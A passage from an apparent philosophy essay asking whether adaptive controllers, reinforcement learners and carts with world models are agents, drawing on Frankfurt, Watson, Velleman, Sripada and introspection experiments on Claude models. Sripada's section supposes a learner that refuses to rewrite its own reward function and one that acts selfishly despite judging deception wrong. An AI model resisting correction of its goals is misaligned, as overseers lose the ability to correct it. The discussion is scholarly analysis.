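Such controllers learn from whatever data the task produces. In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which the controller also acts in order to learn. Suppose that *k* is either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and that the program has two attempts to produce an output of 1, with the aim of minimizing the total squared error. The expected squared error of the first attempt is 4*θ*² + 1, so a program that minimizes only that error sets *θ* to 0. The output is then 0 whichever sign *k* has, so the program learns nothing and does the same again, for a total of 2. If it sets *θ* to 0.1 instead, the expected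 squared error of the first attempt rises slightly, to 1.04. But the output is now either 0.2 or −0.2, which reveals the sign of *k*, so the second attempt can hit the target exactly and the expected total is 1.04.

To find this plan, a program has to predict how each action will affect both the process and the program's own information. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, explain that the mathematician Richard Bellman treated the probabilities of the unknown parameters as part of the situation. He then applied dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from later costs to earlier choices. A dual controller of this kind represents its own uncertainty, though not its body or its motives. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, and Matni and colleagues trace modern reinforcement learning back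 to the approximations developed in response. Engineers still have to strike the balance that Feldbaum described, probing enough to learn about the process without disturbing it too much.

Model predictive control plans ahead but need not learn. The program uses a model to find the best sequence of inputs over a fixed period, called the horizon, applies the first input, measures the result and starts again. For example, the route-planning cart might be moving at 2 metres per second and have to stop at a line 3 metres ahead. Each second, the program can raise the speed by 1 metre per second, lower it by 1 or leave it alone, which gives 27 possible sequences over a horizon of three seconds. Only one stops the cart at the line. The cart keeps its speed for a second and covers 2 metres, slows down and covers 1 more, and then stops. The program applies the first step and measures again. If the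 wheels have slipped and the cart has covered only 1 metre, the rest of the old plan would stop it 1 metre short. A new search finds that the cart should now slow to 1 metre per second, travel at that speed for two seconds and then stop. Real controllers usually solve an optimisation problem instead of listing every sequence, but the cycle is the same.

These methods share different parts of the executive loop:

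| | Changes its own parameters | Has a model of the process | Compares predicted results of options | Acts partly to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with fixed gains | No | No | No | No |
| Model-reference control | Yes | Only an assumed general form | No | No |
| Self-tuning regulator | Yes | Yes, estimated from data | No, it applies a formula | No |
| Dual control | Yes | Yes, with probabilities | Yes | Yes |
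| Model predictive control | Not in its basic form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive loop | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The executive loop has to update its world model, but this may only mean recording the cart's new position or marking an aisle as closed. A cart with a fixed rule of motion and fixed gains could still go through the whole cycle. Its controller would be closest to model predictive control.

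### Reinforcement learning as adaptive control

Butlin's candidates for minimal agency are reinforcement learners, which control theorists have described in their own terms for decades. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991), which also appeared in a control journal the following year, divides control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking problems, the output must follow a given path, as with the robot joint. In optimal control problems, the aim is to make some total, such as cost, as small or as large as possible, and nobody has to specify a path. Adaptive methods for tracking were well known, but those for optimal control were almost all indirect. Sutton and colleagues considered these indirect methods inherently complex because they recompute the controls from an estimated model at every step. They presented reinforcement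 learning as a simpler, direct alternative, with Q-learning as their main example.

The learner from the previous section turns right at a junction because the turn leads to a door worth 10. In control terms, its stored values of 9 and 2 are the controller's parameters, the reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and the correction after each action is the outer loop. The agent description and the control description fit the same program, so the learner could be both a minimal agent, as Butlin's view implies, and an adaptive optimal controller, as the view of Sutton and colleagues implies.

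The direct methods leave out the world model, so they match only part of the executive loop. But Sutton also proposed Dyna, an architecture that learns a world model while it acts and uses it to plan. It considers one action at a time, never whole sequences. The difference between learning with a model and without one is also not always sharp. Many learners that supposedly lack a model store past experiences and repeatedly train on samples from them. Vernade and colleagues point out that one can interpret this store as a kind of model, and training on it as something like planning. This makes it hard to use forward search as the exact boundary between controllers and agents.

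Vernade and colleagues, who include researchers from both fields, conclude that many of the differences between reinforcement learning and control come from assumptions and priorities rather than fundamentally different problems. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly worked with simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without harm, and they judge a method by its scores on standard tasks. Control engineers work with physical machines and want a proof of stability before they worry about the best possible performance. Gibson and Acharya describe a similar contrast between adaptive control and online learning, a branch of machine learning. Adaptive control theorists try to prove that every signal stays bounded and that the error goes to zero. Online learning theorists usually measure regret, which is the total loss minus the loss that the best fixed setting would have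 produced. In the MIT rule example, the squared errors are 1, 0.36, 0.13 and so on, adding up to about 1.56. A program using 0.5 from the start would have had no error, so the regret is also about 1.56.

Vernade and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to make a simulated robot with six joints run, and then stopped its learning. When they later halved the damping in the joints, the robot ran much worse. In another version, the trained program chose target angles for the joints, and a model-reference controller adjusted the torques that moved the joints to those angles. This robot recovered after the same change. To make the combination work, they had to alter the adaptive rule in a way that gave up its theoretical guarantees. Researchers in reinforcement learning would normally call the trained program the agent, but here it was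 fixed, and only the controller underneath it adapted. One part of a machine can adapt while another chooses the targets, so an argument about one ability does not automatically apply to the other.

### The deflationary argument

Set out in steps, the argument for the deflationary view is short:

1. The executive loop is a form of adaptive control.
2. Adaptive controllers are not agents.
3. So running the executive loop does not make a system an agent.

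A person who checks the forecast and decides to take the bus also goes through the executive loop. If the loop is adaptive control and no adaptive controller is an agent, this argument wrongly implies that the person is not an agent. The deflationist presumably means that being an adaptive controller is not enough to make something an agent. People could then be adaptive controllers that also have whatever else agency requires.

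The claim that the loop is adaptive control is false in the narrow sense of the term, in which an outer loop changes the gains of an inner one. The route-planning cart would still compare the ramp with the flat route if all its gains were fixed, and a program that follows the MIT rule adapts without comparing options. Model predictive control does not support the claim either, because its basic form searches ahead but does not adapt.

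The term "adaptive control" has also had wider senses since the field began. In a 1957 definition quoted by Annaswamy and Fradkov, Drenick and Shahbender called a control system adaptive if it monitored its own performance and adjusted its parameters to improve that performance. Other engineers soon proposed definitions based on what the system adapted, what it adapted to, how quickly it adapted or whose viewpoint one took. Bellman and his colleague Robert Kalaba applied the word to decision processes whose designer knows very little about how the system behaves. If adaptive control covers every system that uses feedback to improve how it reaches a target, then it includes both the self-monitoring cart and a version of the executive loop that learns from its results.

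But the more widely the term "adaptive control" is applied, the less obvious it is that adaptive controllers are not agents. Few people would say that a program acts because it repeatedly subtracts a fifth of an error from a number. That program is very simple, though, and the wide sense of the term also covers Q-learning, Dyna and dual controllers that experiment in order to learn. These might be agents even though the MIT rule does not produce one. The dispute is about whether the differences between the simple and complicated systems matter for agency, and calling them all adaptive control does not settle that.

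The deflationist therefore needs a separate reason for denying that adaptive controllers are agents. One possible reason is that engineers choose these systems' goals. In the example, somebody decided that the output should equal *r*, and adaptation will not change that. This is a serious objection, but it applies to any machine whose goal is set from outside, whether or not it is a controller. It rests on the view that an agent must have needs of its own, which is separate from the deflationary argument.

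Another reason might be that the equations already explain everything a controller does, so talk of agency adds nothing. This argument works well for the MIT rule. Anyone who knows the rule, the starting value and the error can predict the next value, and it would not help to add that the controller wants the output to be 1. The argument works less well for the fully loaded cart. The engineer's own explanation is that the cart took the flat route because the program predicted a slower trip by the ramp. That explanation includes alternatives, their predicted results and a selection among them, all of which Adlam, McQueen and Waegell require of an agent. A complete account of the program would have to include them too, so it would not replace the description relied on by those who think the loop is enough for agency.

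### If reflection and homeostasis are control too

Critics of the executive loop sometimes call it mere control and then say what a real agent would have in addition, but the same objection can be made to their additions. The self-monitoring cart, for example, in effect has one more outer loop, which measures the route planner's performance and changes how the cart uses the planner. Someone might think this cart is closer to agency because it keeps track of its own choices and stops relying on bad predictions, but the 1957 definition of adaptive control already included a system monitoring its own performance. Full reflection, in which a system assesses its motives, might also turn out to be a loop that adjusts the goals of the loops inside it.

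Homeostasis is an even clearer case, since a body that keeps its temperature steady while the weather changes is solving a regulation problem. The same may be true of brains, which research on habits and planning already describes as running two controllers in parallel. In the other direction, Vernade and colleagues report that ideas about how dopamine strengthens connections in the brain inspired temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

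The generalised deflationary argument is that the executive loop, self-monitoring, homeostasis and perhaps everything a brain does are kinds of control, and that control does not make an agent. If so, either there are no agents or something else makes people agents. Most people would rather give up one of the premises than accept that nobody has ever acted. Critics who think that reflection or the needs of living things make something an agent have a particular reason to avoid the phrase "only control", because it would count against their own proposals too.

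The deflationist's best reply is to concede that a controller can be an agent, since people are both, but to hold that describing something as a controller does not yet show that it is an agent. A person can be truly described as a controller, or as weighing 70 kg, but neither description includes what makes the person an agent. The deflationist adds that a list of the route-planning cart's model, search, gains and sensors describes it completely, whereas a list of a person's control loops would omit a good deal.

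This reply is coherent, and those who think the loop is sufficient have to explain why this arrangement of control loops amounts to acting when simpler ones do not. They can answer that comparing options makes the difference. For the reply to succeed, the deflationist has to say what a list of a person's control loops would leave out, and why action requires it. Possible answers include conscious experience, reflection that is more than another loop, and a stake in what happens, but each needs its own defence. Without such an answer, the deflationary view is only a demand that everyone defend their account of what action requires, including those who hold that modelling, predicting and choosing are enough.

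### Adaptation as what agency consists in

One can also accept that the executive loop is a kind of adaptive control and conclude that the cart is therefore an agent. Perhaps an agent just is a device whose behaviour depends on its own consequences, so that the device and its surroundings together move towards some target state from many different starting points. On this reading, the cart can't be a controller of this kind without being an agent, just as someone can't speak French without speaking a language.

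The scripted cart fails this test. The feedback cart passes it within narrow limits, and the route-planning cart passes it in a wider range of conditions. The route-planning cart's search also moves towards a target, a workable plan, inside the larger loop that moves the cart. But search is only one effective way to adapt, and a system can adapt without it. A tree grows towards the light and changes its roots when its source of water moves, and as far as anyone knows it does so without comparing imagined futures.

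This reading makes agency very common. A thermostat has it to a small degree, and so does every cell that regulates anything. Critics may reasonably object that this changes the subject, because the original question was about what people do when they act. The reading also needs some way to exclude a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom wherever it is released. A defender can point out that the marble does not sense where it is or correct its course. The shape of the bowl brings it back, and on a flat table it would roll away. But a feedback cart also depends on its surroundings, since it needs a charger and a floor to keep moving. The distinction therefore seems to rest on how much of the correcting happens inside the device, which is again a matter of degree.

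Räz (2016) makes a narrower proposal in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that an agent must have control over what it does and can only acquire this control by learning. Räz does not claim that learning is sufficient for agency. "Control" here means that the mechanism producing the behaviour belongs to the agent and is not simply something a designer put there, which differs from the engineering sense of the word. Räz has in mind a thin notion of agency that does not require intentions or represented reasons.

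Räz illustrates the idea with a simple learning program, the Projective Simulation model, which plays a defender in a game. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step. The defender must move the same way as the attacker to block it, but at first its responses to the arrows are random. For each arrow, the program stores two weights, one for each move. Both start at 1, and the probability of a move is its weight divided by the sum of the two. In the basic version, each successful block adds 1 to the weight for that arrow and move. After one success with an arrow, the program makes the right move for it with probability 2/3, and after eight successes with probability 9/10. Räz does not count the early moves as actions, because they come from the designers' settings and a random number. The later moves depend on probabilities that nobody set, and he thinks one can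 interpret these moves as very rudimentary actions.

The comparison with other programs supports his case. One program has the correct responses built in, so it blocks every attack from the start, while another chooses at random and blocks half of them. After 250 rounds the experimenters reverse the meaning of the arrows. The first program's success rate drops from 100 percent to zero and stays there. One version of the learning program drops from over 90 percent to under 10, then climbs back as it learns the new meanings. Versions that forget faster do slightly worse while the rules stay the same, but they recover sooner.

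A program that repeats a move after a reward and switches after a failure is a harder case for Räz. It handles the reversal easily, and its behaviour depends on its history. Räz still denies that it is a candidate for agency, because the designers fixed its response to every possible history. Real learning, he says, must change the mechanism itself. But the designers also wrote the rule by which the learning program changes its weights, and that rule fixes the probability of each move after any history. Both programs store something about the past and follow a fixed instruction for using it. The learning program stores more and can reach states its designers did not foresee, but this looks like a difference of degree. Räz partly accepts the point. He grants that its designers still choose the program's structure and learning rule, and he regards these limits as obstacles that more flexible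 programs could reduce.

Some devices that the deflationist offers as obvious non-agents would also meet Räz's condition. The program that follows the MIT rule reaches a gain of 0.5 by interacting with the process, and its designer did not know that value, so it has acquired this part of its mechanism in the way Räz describes. He need not call it an agent, since he only claims that learning is necessary. But if he is right, the outer loop of an adaptive controller is a step towards agency, and a planner with a fixed model and fixed gains lacks something essential however far ahead it searches.

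Other versions of the learning program take over more of the designers' work. One groups its inputs by shared features and adds these categories to its own structure. In a game where every arrow has a colour that never appears again, the basic program never receives the same input twice, so its moves stay random. The version that generalises can learn to ignore colour and respond to direction. Räz holds that in this setting only the version that generalises is a candidate for agency. He makes a similar point about speed, since the situation may change before a slow program can respond or learn anything. In all these versions, the designers still decide what earns a reward.

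## The view that an agent must reflect on itself

Räz's learning programs change how they respond to an arrow, but they never change what counts as a success. People sometimes change their goals after reflecting on their motives. For example, someone who notices that she stays late at work mainly because she fears her manager may decide that she doesn't want to act on that fear, and start going home at five. On one view of agency, a system can act only if it can reflect in this way. The executive loop finds good ways to reach a goal but never examines the goal, so on this view a machine that just runs the loop would only be carrying out whatever goals it happened to contain.

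### Three kinds of self-model

A self-model can represent a system's position, its body, or its motives and decisions, and a system can represent one of these without the others. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to represent its own place in the world, so a defender of the loop might reply that the loop already includes a self-model. But an agent could meet this requirement without representing its motives or decisions.

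The route-planning cart models its own position as a point and a direction on its map. It could store the same data about a forklift, but it plans every route from this point, and that use makes the record a model of the cart itself. If the point is off by one aisle, the cart turns into the wrong aisle.

An agent's model of its own body can also be wrong. If a cart is 80 centimetres wide but its program stores the width as 60, the cart will try to drive through a 70-centimetre gap. Some robots learn much richer models of their bodies, but modelling one's own shape is not reflection.

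The cart's route depends only on travel time, and an accurate self-model of its motives would record that. Suppose instead that engineers add a screen to display the reason for each choice, and it always shows "safest route". This self-model is false, but the cart drives exactly as before because the program doesn't use the screen's text to select a route. Errors about the cart's position or body soon affect its driving, but an error about its motives has no effect unless the system uses its representation of those motives to decide what to do.

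Changing the screen to "fastest route" would make the cart's self-model true, but the cart would still not be reflecting. To reflect, it would also have to assess whether speed should determine its route, and choose routes differently if it concluded that speed should not. Even the self-monitoring cart can assess and revise only its predictions in this way.

### Second-order volitions

The view draws mainly on Harry Frankfurt (1971), who asked in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, and Frankfurt thought some even appear to deliberate. He believed that only humans also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have certain first-order desires.

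Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The physician doesn't want to take the drug, and he may make sure that he can't. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be one's will, the desire that moves one to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

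Frankfurt calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he includes very young children and all non-human animals with desires in this class. He compares two addicts who both take a drug whenever they crave it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. When he gives in, he can sensibly say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on.

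Frankfurt allows that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what it wants, as a wanton addict may have to when the drug is hard to find. The route-planning cart works out how to reach its goal without considering whether to have that goal, so if the goal counts as a desire, the cart is a rational wanton. However, Frankfurt defines wantons as *agents* who are not persons. His account of what makes an agent a person does not support the claim that a wanton cannot act, so anyone who makes reflection a condition of agency needs a further argument.

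### Why the higher-order desire should speak for the agent

Four years later, Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. He argued that these volitions are only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them a special claim to be what the person really wants.

Suppose, for example, that the cart's program gives recharging a strength of 6 and delivering a strength of 5, and the stronger of the two controls the motor. Engineers then add a second-order unit that favours delivering and raises its strength by 2, so delivering wins by 7 to 6. The unit has only added another number to the comparison. Nothing so far makes it represent the cart any more than the drive to recharge does, so its support for delivering doesn't establish that the cart identifies with its desire to deliver.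 A third-order unit could support or oppose the second-order one, but we would then have to ask whether the third-order unit represents the cart.

Frankfurt saw that the series could go on forever, but replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires, because a decisive commitment leaves no further question at any higher level. Watson thinks this reply is either arbitrary or an admission that what matters is commitment, rather than the ordering of desires. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, without forming desires about their desires. According to T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt focuses more in his later articles on which of their higher-order attitudes people identify with wholeheartedly. This describes people well, but it doesn't obviously help with machines. The cart's second-order unit faces no opposition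 from above only because the engineers didn't build a third-order unit, and that lack of opposition hardly amounts to a commitment.

Watson proposes distinguishing what someone values from what she desires. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but see nothing good about doing it. Watson calls the considerations behind a person's judgements about what to do her valuational system, and those that move her to act her motivational system. She acts freely to the extent that her values move her. She can reject some of her values on the basis of others, but she cannot reject them all at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to do so. This is a reason to treat her values as her own point of view, and it doesn't start a regress.

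Watson also thinks that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. If so, the cart may lack something other than a self-model. He contrasts Hume's and Plato's pictures of practical reason. On Hume's picture, reason takes the values of outcomes as given and calculates which action has the highest expected value, as Adlam and colleagues' formula does. On Plato's picture, reason also judges what the outcomes are worth, and this judgement can conflict with appetite. A cart with a single scoring rule cannot have this conflict, because the score that ranks the routes also moves the cart.

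### The agent missing from the story

Frankfurt and Watson were writing about free will and free action. David Velleman's 1992 article *What Happens When Someone Acts?* comes closer to an argument about agency itself. It criticises the standard theory, which explains an action by the beliefs and desires that cause it. Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* lists the cases that trouble Velleman, including an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and someone who explains her behaviour by saying that her resentment was speaking, not she. In both cases beliefs and desires cause the behaviour, but Velleman thinks the person does not take part in it as she would in a full action. He concludes that beliefs and desires do not "add up to the agent's being involved".

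According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman fills the gap by looking for a mental attitude that can play the agent's part and that the agent cannot disown, rather than a self outside the ordinary course of causes. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone can disown her resentment by asking whether it gives her a good reason to speak. But if she asks whether she has a good reason to care about reasons, she is already relying on the desire she is questioning. An attitude of this kind might therefore stop Watson's regress. The route-planning cart turns because of its stored goal and its prediction, and it has no comparable attitude from which it could disown either of them.

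Michael Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard theory fails to explain self-governance, but he doesn't think the explanation requires an attitude that nobody could disown. He appeals to "self-governing policies", which determine which desires a person treats as justifying reasons when she deliberates. For example, she might have a policy of never counting anger as a reason to send an email. He argues that such policies represent the person's own standpoint because they guide her deliberation in this way and help to organise her life over time. She can also re-examine and revise them.

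Bratman's account may be the easiest of these to apply to a machine. Engineers could give the cart a stored rule that excludes certain goals from its comparisons, and the program could consult the rule every day for years. Revising the rule would be harder, because the cart would have to change it for reasons it could assess, and not merely have it changed by an engineer or a fixed formula.

Christine Korsgaard connects agency with self-governance even more closely. She holds that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they can endorse on reflection. Fritz McDonald objects that her approach does not adequately allow for responsibility for immoral or irrational acts. If an act is fully someone's own only when it meets the standards that unify her, her worst acts seem not to be fully hers. McDonald suggests that philosophers in Korsgaard's Kantian tradition should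 consider Frankfurt's account of responsibility, since a person can wholly endorse a bad desire.

Alfred Mele rejects Velleman's starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that no desire could be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. He also thinks that a person who fails to identify with her motive still takes part in what she does, though in a defective way. This seems right about the woman who spoke out of resentment. She was the one who spoke, and the person she insulted may reasonably expect an apology from her.

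Hornsby thinks that anyone who looks for an agent among mental states and events has already left the agent out. Hume considered what happens inside the body when someone moves a limb, and he concluded that people have no power to move their limbs, only a power to set off some unknown process in their nerves. Hornsby thinks he reached this strange conclusion because his description left out the human being. In her example, a person tries to raise his arm, but a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement. The arm goes up because he tried to raise it, but on her account he did not raise it, because he did not exercise his capacity to raise his arm at will. That capacity belongs to the whole human being.

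If Hornsby is right, only the cart as a whole could act, so it would also be a mistake to search its program for a module that is the agent, whether a planner or a unit for reflection. But Hornsby assumes that people can do things intentionally and doesn't break this capacity down into simpler parts, so her account doesn't show which machines have it.

### Infants, animals and full-blooded agency

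If agency required reflection, neither a baby reaching for a rattle nor a dog digging up a bone would be acting. Burge's 2009 work on primitive agency sets a standard of coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, which creatures can meet without having any beliefs, let alone beliefs about their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even the standard theory seems too demanding for simple organisms, because it explains agency by mental states that represent things, and some creatures seem to act without such states. Requiring second-order volitions would make this problem worse.

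Spontaneous adult behaviour is less of a problem for this view. Frankfurt points out that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or struggle. They have the will they want, although they did not stop to examine it. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) adds that reflection impairs our capacity for "untroubled spontaneity" by dividing us into an observer and an observed.

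Defenders of the view usually respond to the case of infants and animals by saying that only "full-blooded" agency requires reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action distinguishes several levels, including the purposeful activity of a spider, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human beings. Tomasello's account of how agency evolved likewise places monitoring one's own decisions above simpler kinds of agency. This is a good response, but it gives up the claim that every agent must reflect on itself. A spider can act without being able to reflect, so the cart's inability to reflect does not show that it cannot act.

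### The argument from responsibility

Reflection might still be necessary for responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame a creature that could never have assessed its motives. Frankfurt ties responsibility to endorsement and does not require that the person could have acted otherwise. He describes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. This willing addict would take the drug even if he did not want the craving to move him. He may still be morally responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

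Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a large class of machines cannot be responsible for anything, however well they reason. A reinforcement learner has a reward function, which specifies what the learner pursues for its own sake. Designers set this function in a machine, and biology would set it in an animal. Suppose the function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The learner might go to the grapes by accident, or because it has not yet learned where the cheese is. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose the cheese. Sripada then replaces the cheese with a bad outcome and the grapes with a good one, and concludes that a learner with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good instead.

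The learner also cannot learn a better reward function, because it judges any improvement by the function it already has. Suppose it could rewrite its program to value grapes at 10 and cheese at 0. It would predict that the rewritten version would collect only grapes, which its present function values at 0, so it would leave the program alone. Sripada concludes that such a learner is not morally responsible for the bad things it does. Unlike some older arguments against responsibility, this one does not depend on whether the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

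Sripada considers several changes that might solve the learner's problem. A larger world with more choices doesn't help, since the same reward function still ranks the choices. Adding randomness only makes the learner less predictable. Engineers might add a higher-order function that selects among candidate reward functions, but they would have to specify that function in advance too. This difficulty resembles Watson's regress, and it counts against the idea that an extra layer of reflection will make a machine responsible.

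The learner might instead get its reward for doing whatever morality requires, and work out for itself what that is. Sripada answers that another learner could just as well start with a reward for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. This second learner might conclude by reasoning that deceiving people is wrong, but that conclusion would not affect what it did.

Another suggestion is that learners with different initial aims might converge on good ones, just as people with different opinions can converge on the truth given enough evidence, as long as none of them starts out completely certain. Sripada replies that opinions correspond to the learner's estimates of what its actions will bring, which do improve with experience. The reward function instead corresponds to the rule that scores opinions for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

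The argument is weakest where it moves from a fixed reward function to a lack of responsibility. Sripada measures competence by the reward function, so a competent learner almost by definition never acts against it. Frankfurt would say that the willing addict is in a similar position and may be responsible anyway. He also denies that only one party can be responsible for an outcome. If two people flick separate switches at the same moment, and either switch would have turned on the light, both are fully responsible for its going on. By the same reasoning, a machine would not be excused merely because designers chose its goals.

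Sripada accepts that the conclusion would extend to people if they are reinforcement learners, and calls whether they are an open empirical question. Someone certain that adults are often responsible could therefore infer either that people are not such learners or that a fixed reward function is no excuse. Sripada calls reinforcement learners agents throughout, and the argument gives no reason to think that they cannot act.

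### Experiments on introspection in language models

The carts have almost nothing to report about themselves. Language models readily produce statements about their own thoughts and motives, but they learned from text in which people talk about theirs, so a fluent statement is poor evidence of reflection. Several researchers have investigated whether such statements depend on what is happening inside the model.

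*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. This dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also represent the state *as* its own. If someone stimulates a network so that it tends to produce "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the completion only expresses that tendency and does not meet the fourth condition. Lindsey's evidence for the fourth condition is indirect.

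The main experiment used concept injection. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of several Claude models, made by his employer Anthropic, just before they responded to a request to talk about a given word. He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern associated with that word. He then added this pattern to a model's activations while it processed a prompt explaining that researchers might inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly.

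Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns before unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so the injections were not simply making the model agreeable. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

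*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the prompt. Researchers injected one of nine concepts, such as bread or death, into the stored results of a model's earlier processing, then asked the model whether an injection had occurred. Without further information, the injection made a negligible difference to the answers. When the model first received a document explaining how it might have access to such stored results, it reported 39.9 percent of the injections and wrongly reported one in only 0.8 percent of the cases without an injection. With a poetic document instead, the probability of a "yes" was 47 percent even without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered it.

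Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model can recognise its own decisions. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the answer had been an accident, the model usually answered that it had. In other trials he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model then called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. He also injected an unrelated word to control for the effects of injection in general. Injecting "bread" only after the forced answer did not have a similar effect. The model's answer about whether it intended the word therefore seems to depend partly on earlier internal states, which is why changing those states could make the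 answer false.

Lindsey also tested whether models could control their internal states. He asked them to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The internal pattern for the word was stronger when models were told to think about it, though it often stayed above its normal level when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Lindsey notes that this ability may not require introspective awareness.

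Studies of learned tendencies are more relevant to motives than studies of injected words. In a study that Lindsey summarises, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by giving randomly selected weights to different features of the options. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. But when Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given situation, all the models they tested did only slightly better than chance.

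### From reports to reflection that governs action

A model that accurately reports its weights is like the cart after engineers correct its screen. Researchers could extend Plunkett and colleagues' method to test whether such a model also reflects on itself.

Suppose that researchers train a model to choose flats for a client, with a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on the journey to work. Flat A scores 9 for price and 2 for the journey, for a total of 6.9. Flat B scores 5 and 9, for a total of 6.2, so the model chooses A. The researchers then provide information that bears on the weights, such as the fact that long journeys cost this client her last job. With equal weights, A would score 5.5 and B would score 7. To count as reflection that governs action, the model's reports would have to meet several conditions:

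- The report must follow the weights. If researchers alter the weights inside the model, the report should change to match.
- The assessment must respond to reasons. The model should judge the weight on price too high for this client, but not for one who works from home.
- The assessment must change the choice. The model should switch to B without an instruction to do so, and it should return to A if researchers suppress the internal state that carries the assessment.
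- The change must not be mere obedience. If the model would adopt any weights that someone recommended, however bad the grounds, it is following instructions and not its own assessment.

The suppression test matters most, because a model could switch to B directly in response to the information about the client and produce the assessment afterwards as commentary. Bratman would presumably also want the new weighting to persist into later decisions and remain open to revision. The experiments described here provide some evidence that reports depend on internal states and, separately, that instructions can change those states, but none tested whether a model's own assessment of a motive changed its later behaviour.

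Positive results on all these tests would remove the suspicion that a model's statements about its motives are only talk, but self-monitoring could still be just one more control loop. Watson could still ask why the state that carries the assessment should count as the model's own any more than the weights it corrects.

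## The view that an agent must sense its own agency through the body

When you raise your arm, you usually feel that you are the one raising it, without having to examine your motives. On another view of agency, this feeling matters more than reflection, and a system acts only if it senses through its body that it is acting. Most psychologists who study this sense of agency want to explain how it arises in people, who are already agents, so making it a condition of agency takes a further argument. The argument is roughly that an agent is the source of some events and not others, and a system that cannot tell which events it causes has nothing it could treat as its own doing.

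### Command, copy and comparison

The standard explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. Patrick Haggard's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds an early form of the idea in the work of Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked why the world seems to stay still when our eyes move. Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image on the retina will shift, and subtracts this prediction from the actual image before we become aware of it. The comparator model applies the same idea to movements in general:

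1. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles.
2. It also sends a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to an internal model of the limb.
3. The internal model predicts the sensations that the movement will produce.
4. The senses report what actually happened.
5. The brain subtracts one from the other, and if nothing is left, the person feels that the movement was her own doing.

Suppose you move your hand to the right without looking at it, and the internal model predicts a movement of 20 centimetres. If signals from your muscles and joints also indicate 20, the movement feels like yours. If someone knocks your elbow and the signals indicate 26, the difference of 6 centimetres is a sign that something other than your command affected the movement. The strength of that sign depends on how precise the predictions are. If they are normally right to within 1 centimetre, something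 must have interfered, but if they are often wrong by 5 or 10, a difference of 6 means very little and the brain has to rely on other evidence. In *An interoceptive predictive coding model of conscious presence*, Seth, Suzuki and Critchley (2012) use this point to explain why some people with schizophrenia experience their own actions as having outside causes. On their account, these people's predictions are imprecise, so they depend more on external cues.

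The same subtraction would work in a machine. When the forklift bumped the route-planning cart, the motor had received no command, so the predicted distance was 0 metres, but the measured distance was 2 metres. When the motor later drove the cart 2 metres further, the prediction matched the measurement. The cart's program already checks its predictions against its sensors, so engineers would only need to add an instruction that labels the first movement as something that happened to the cart and the second as something the cart did. If sensing one's own agency means no more than this, a machine could easily do it.

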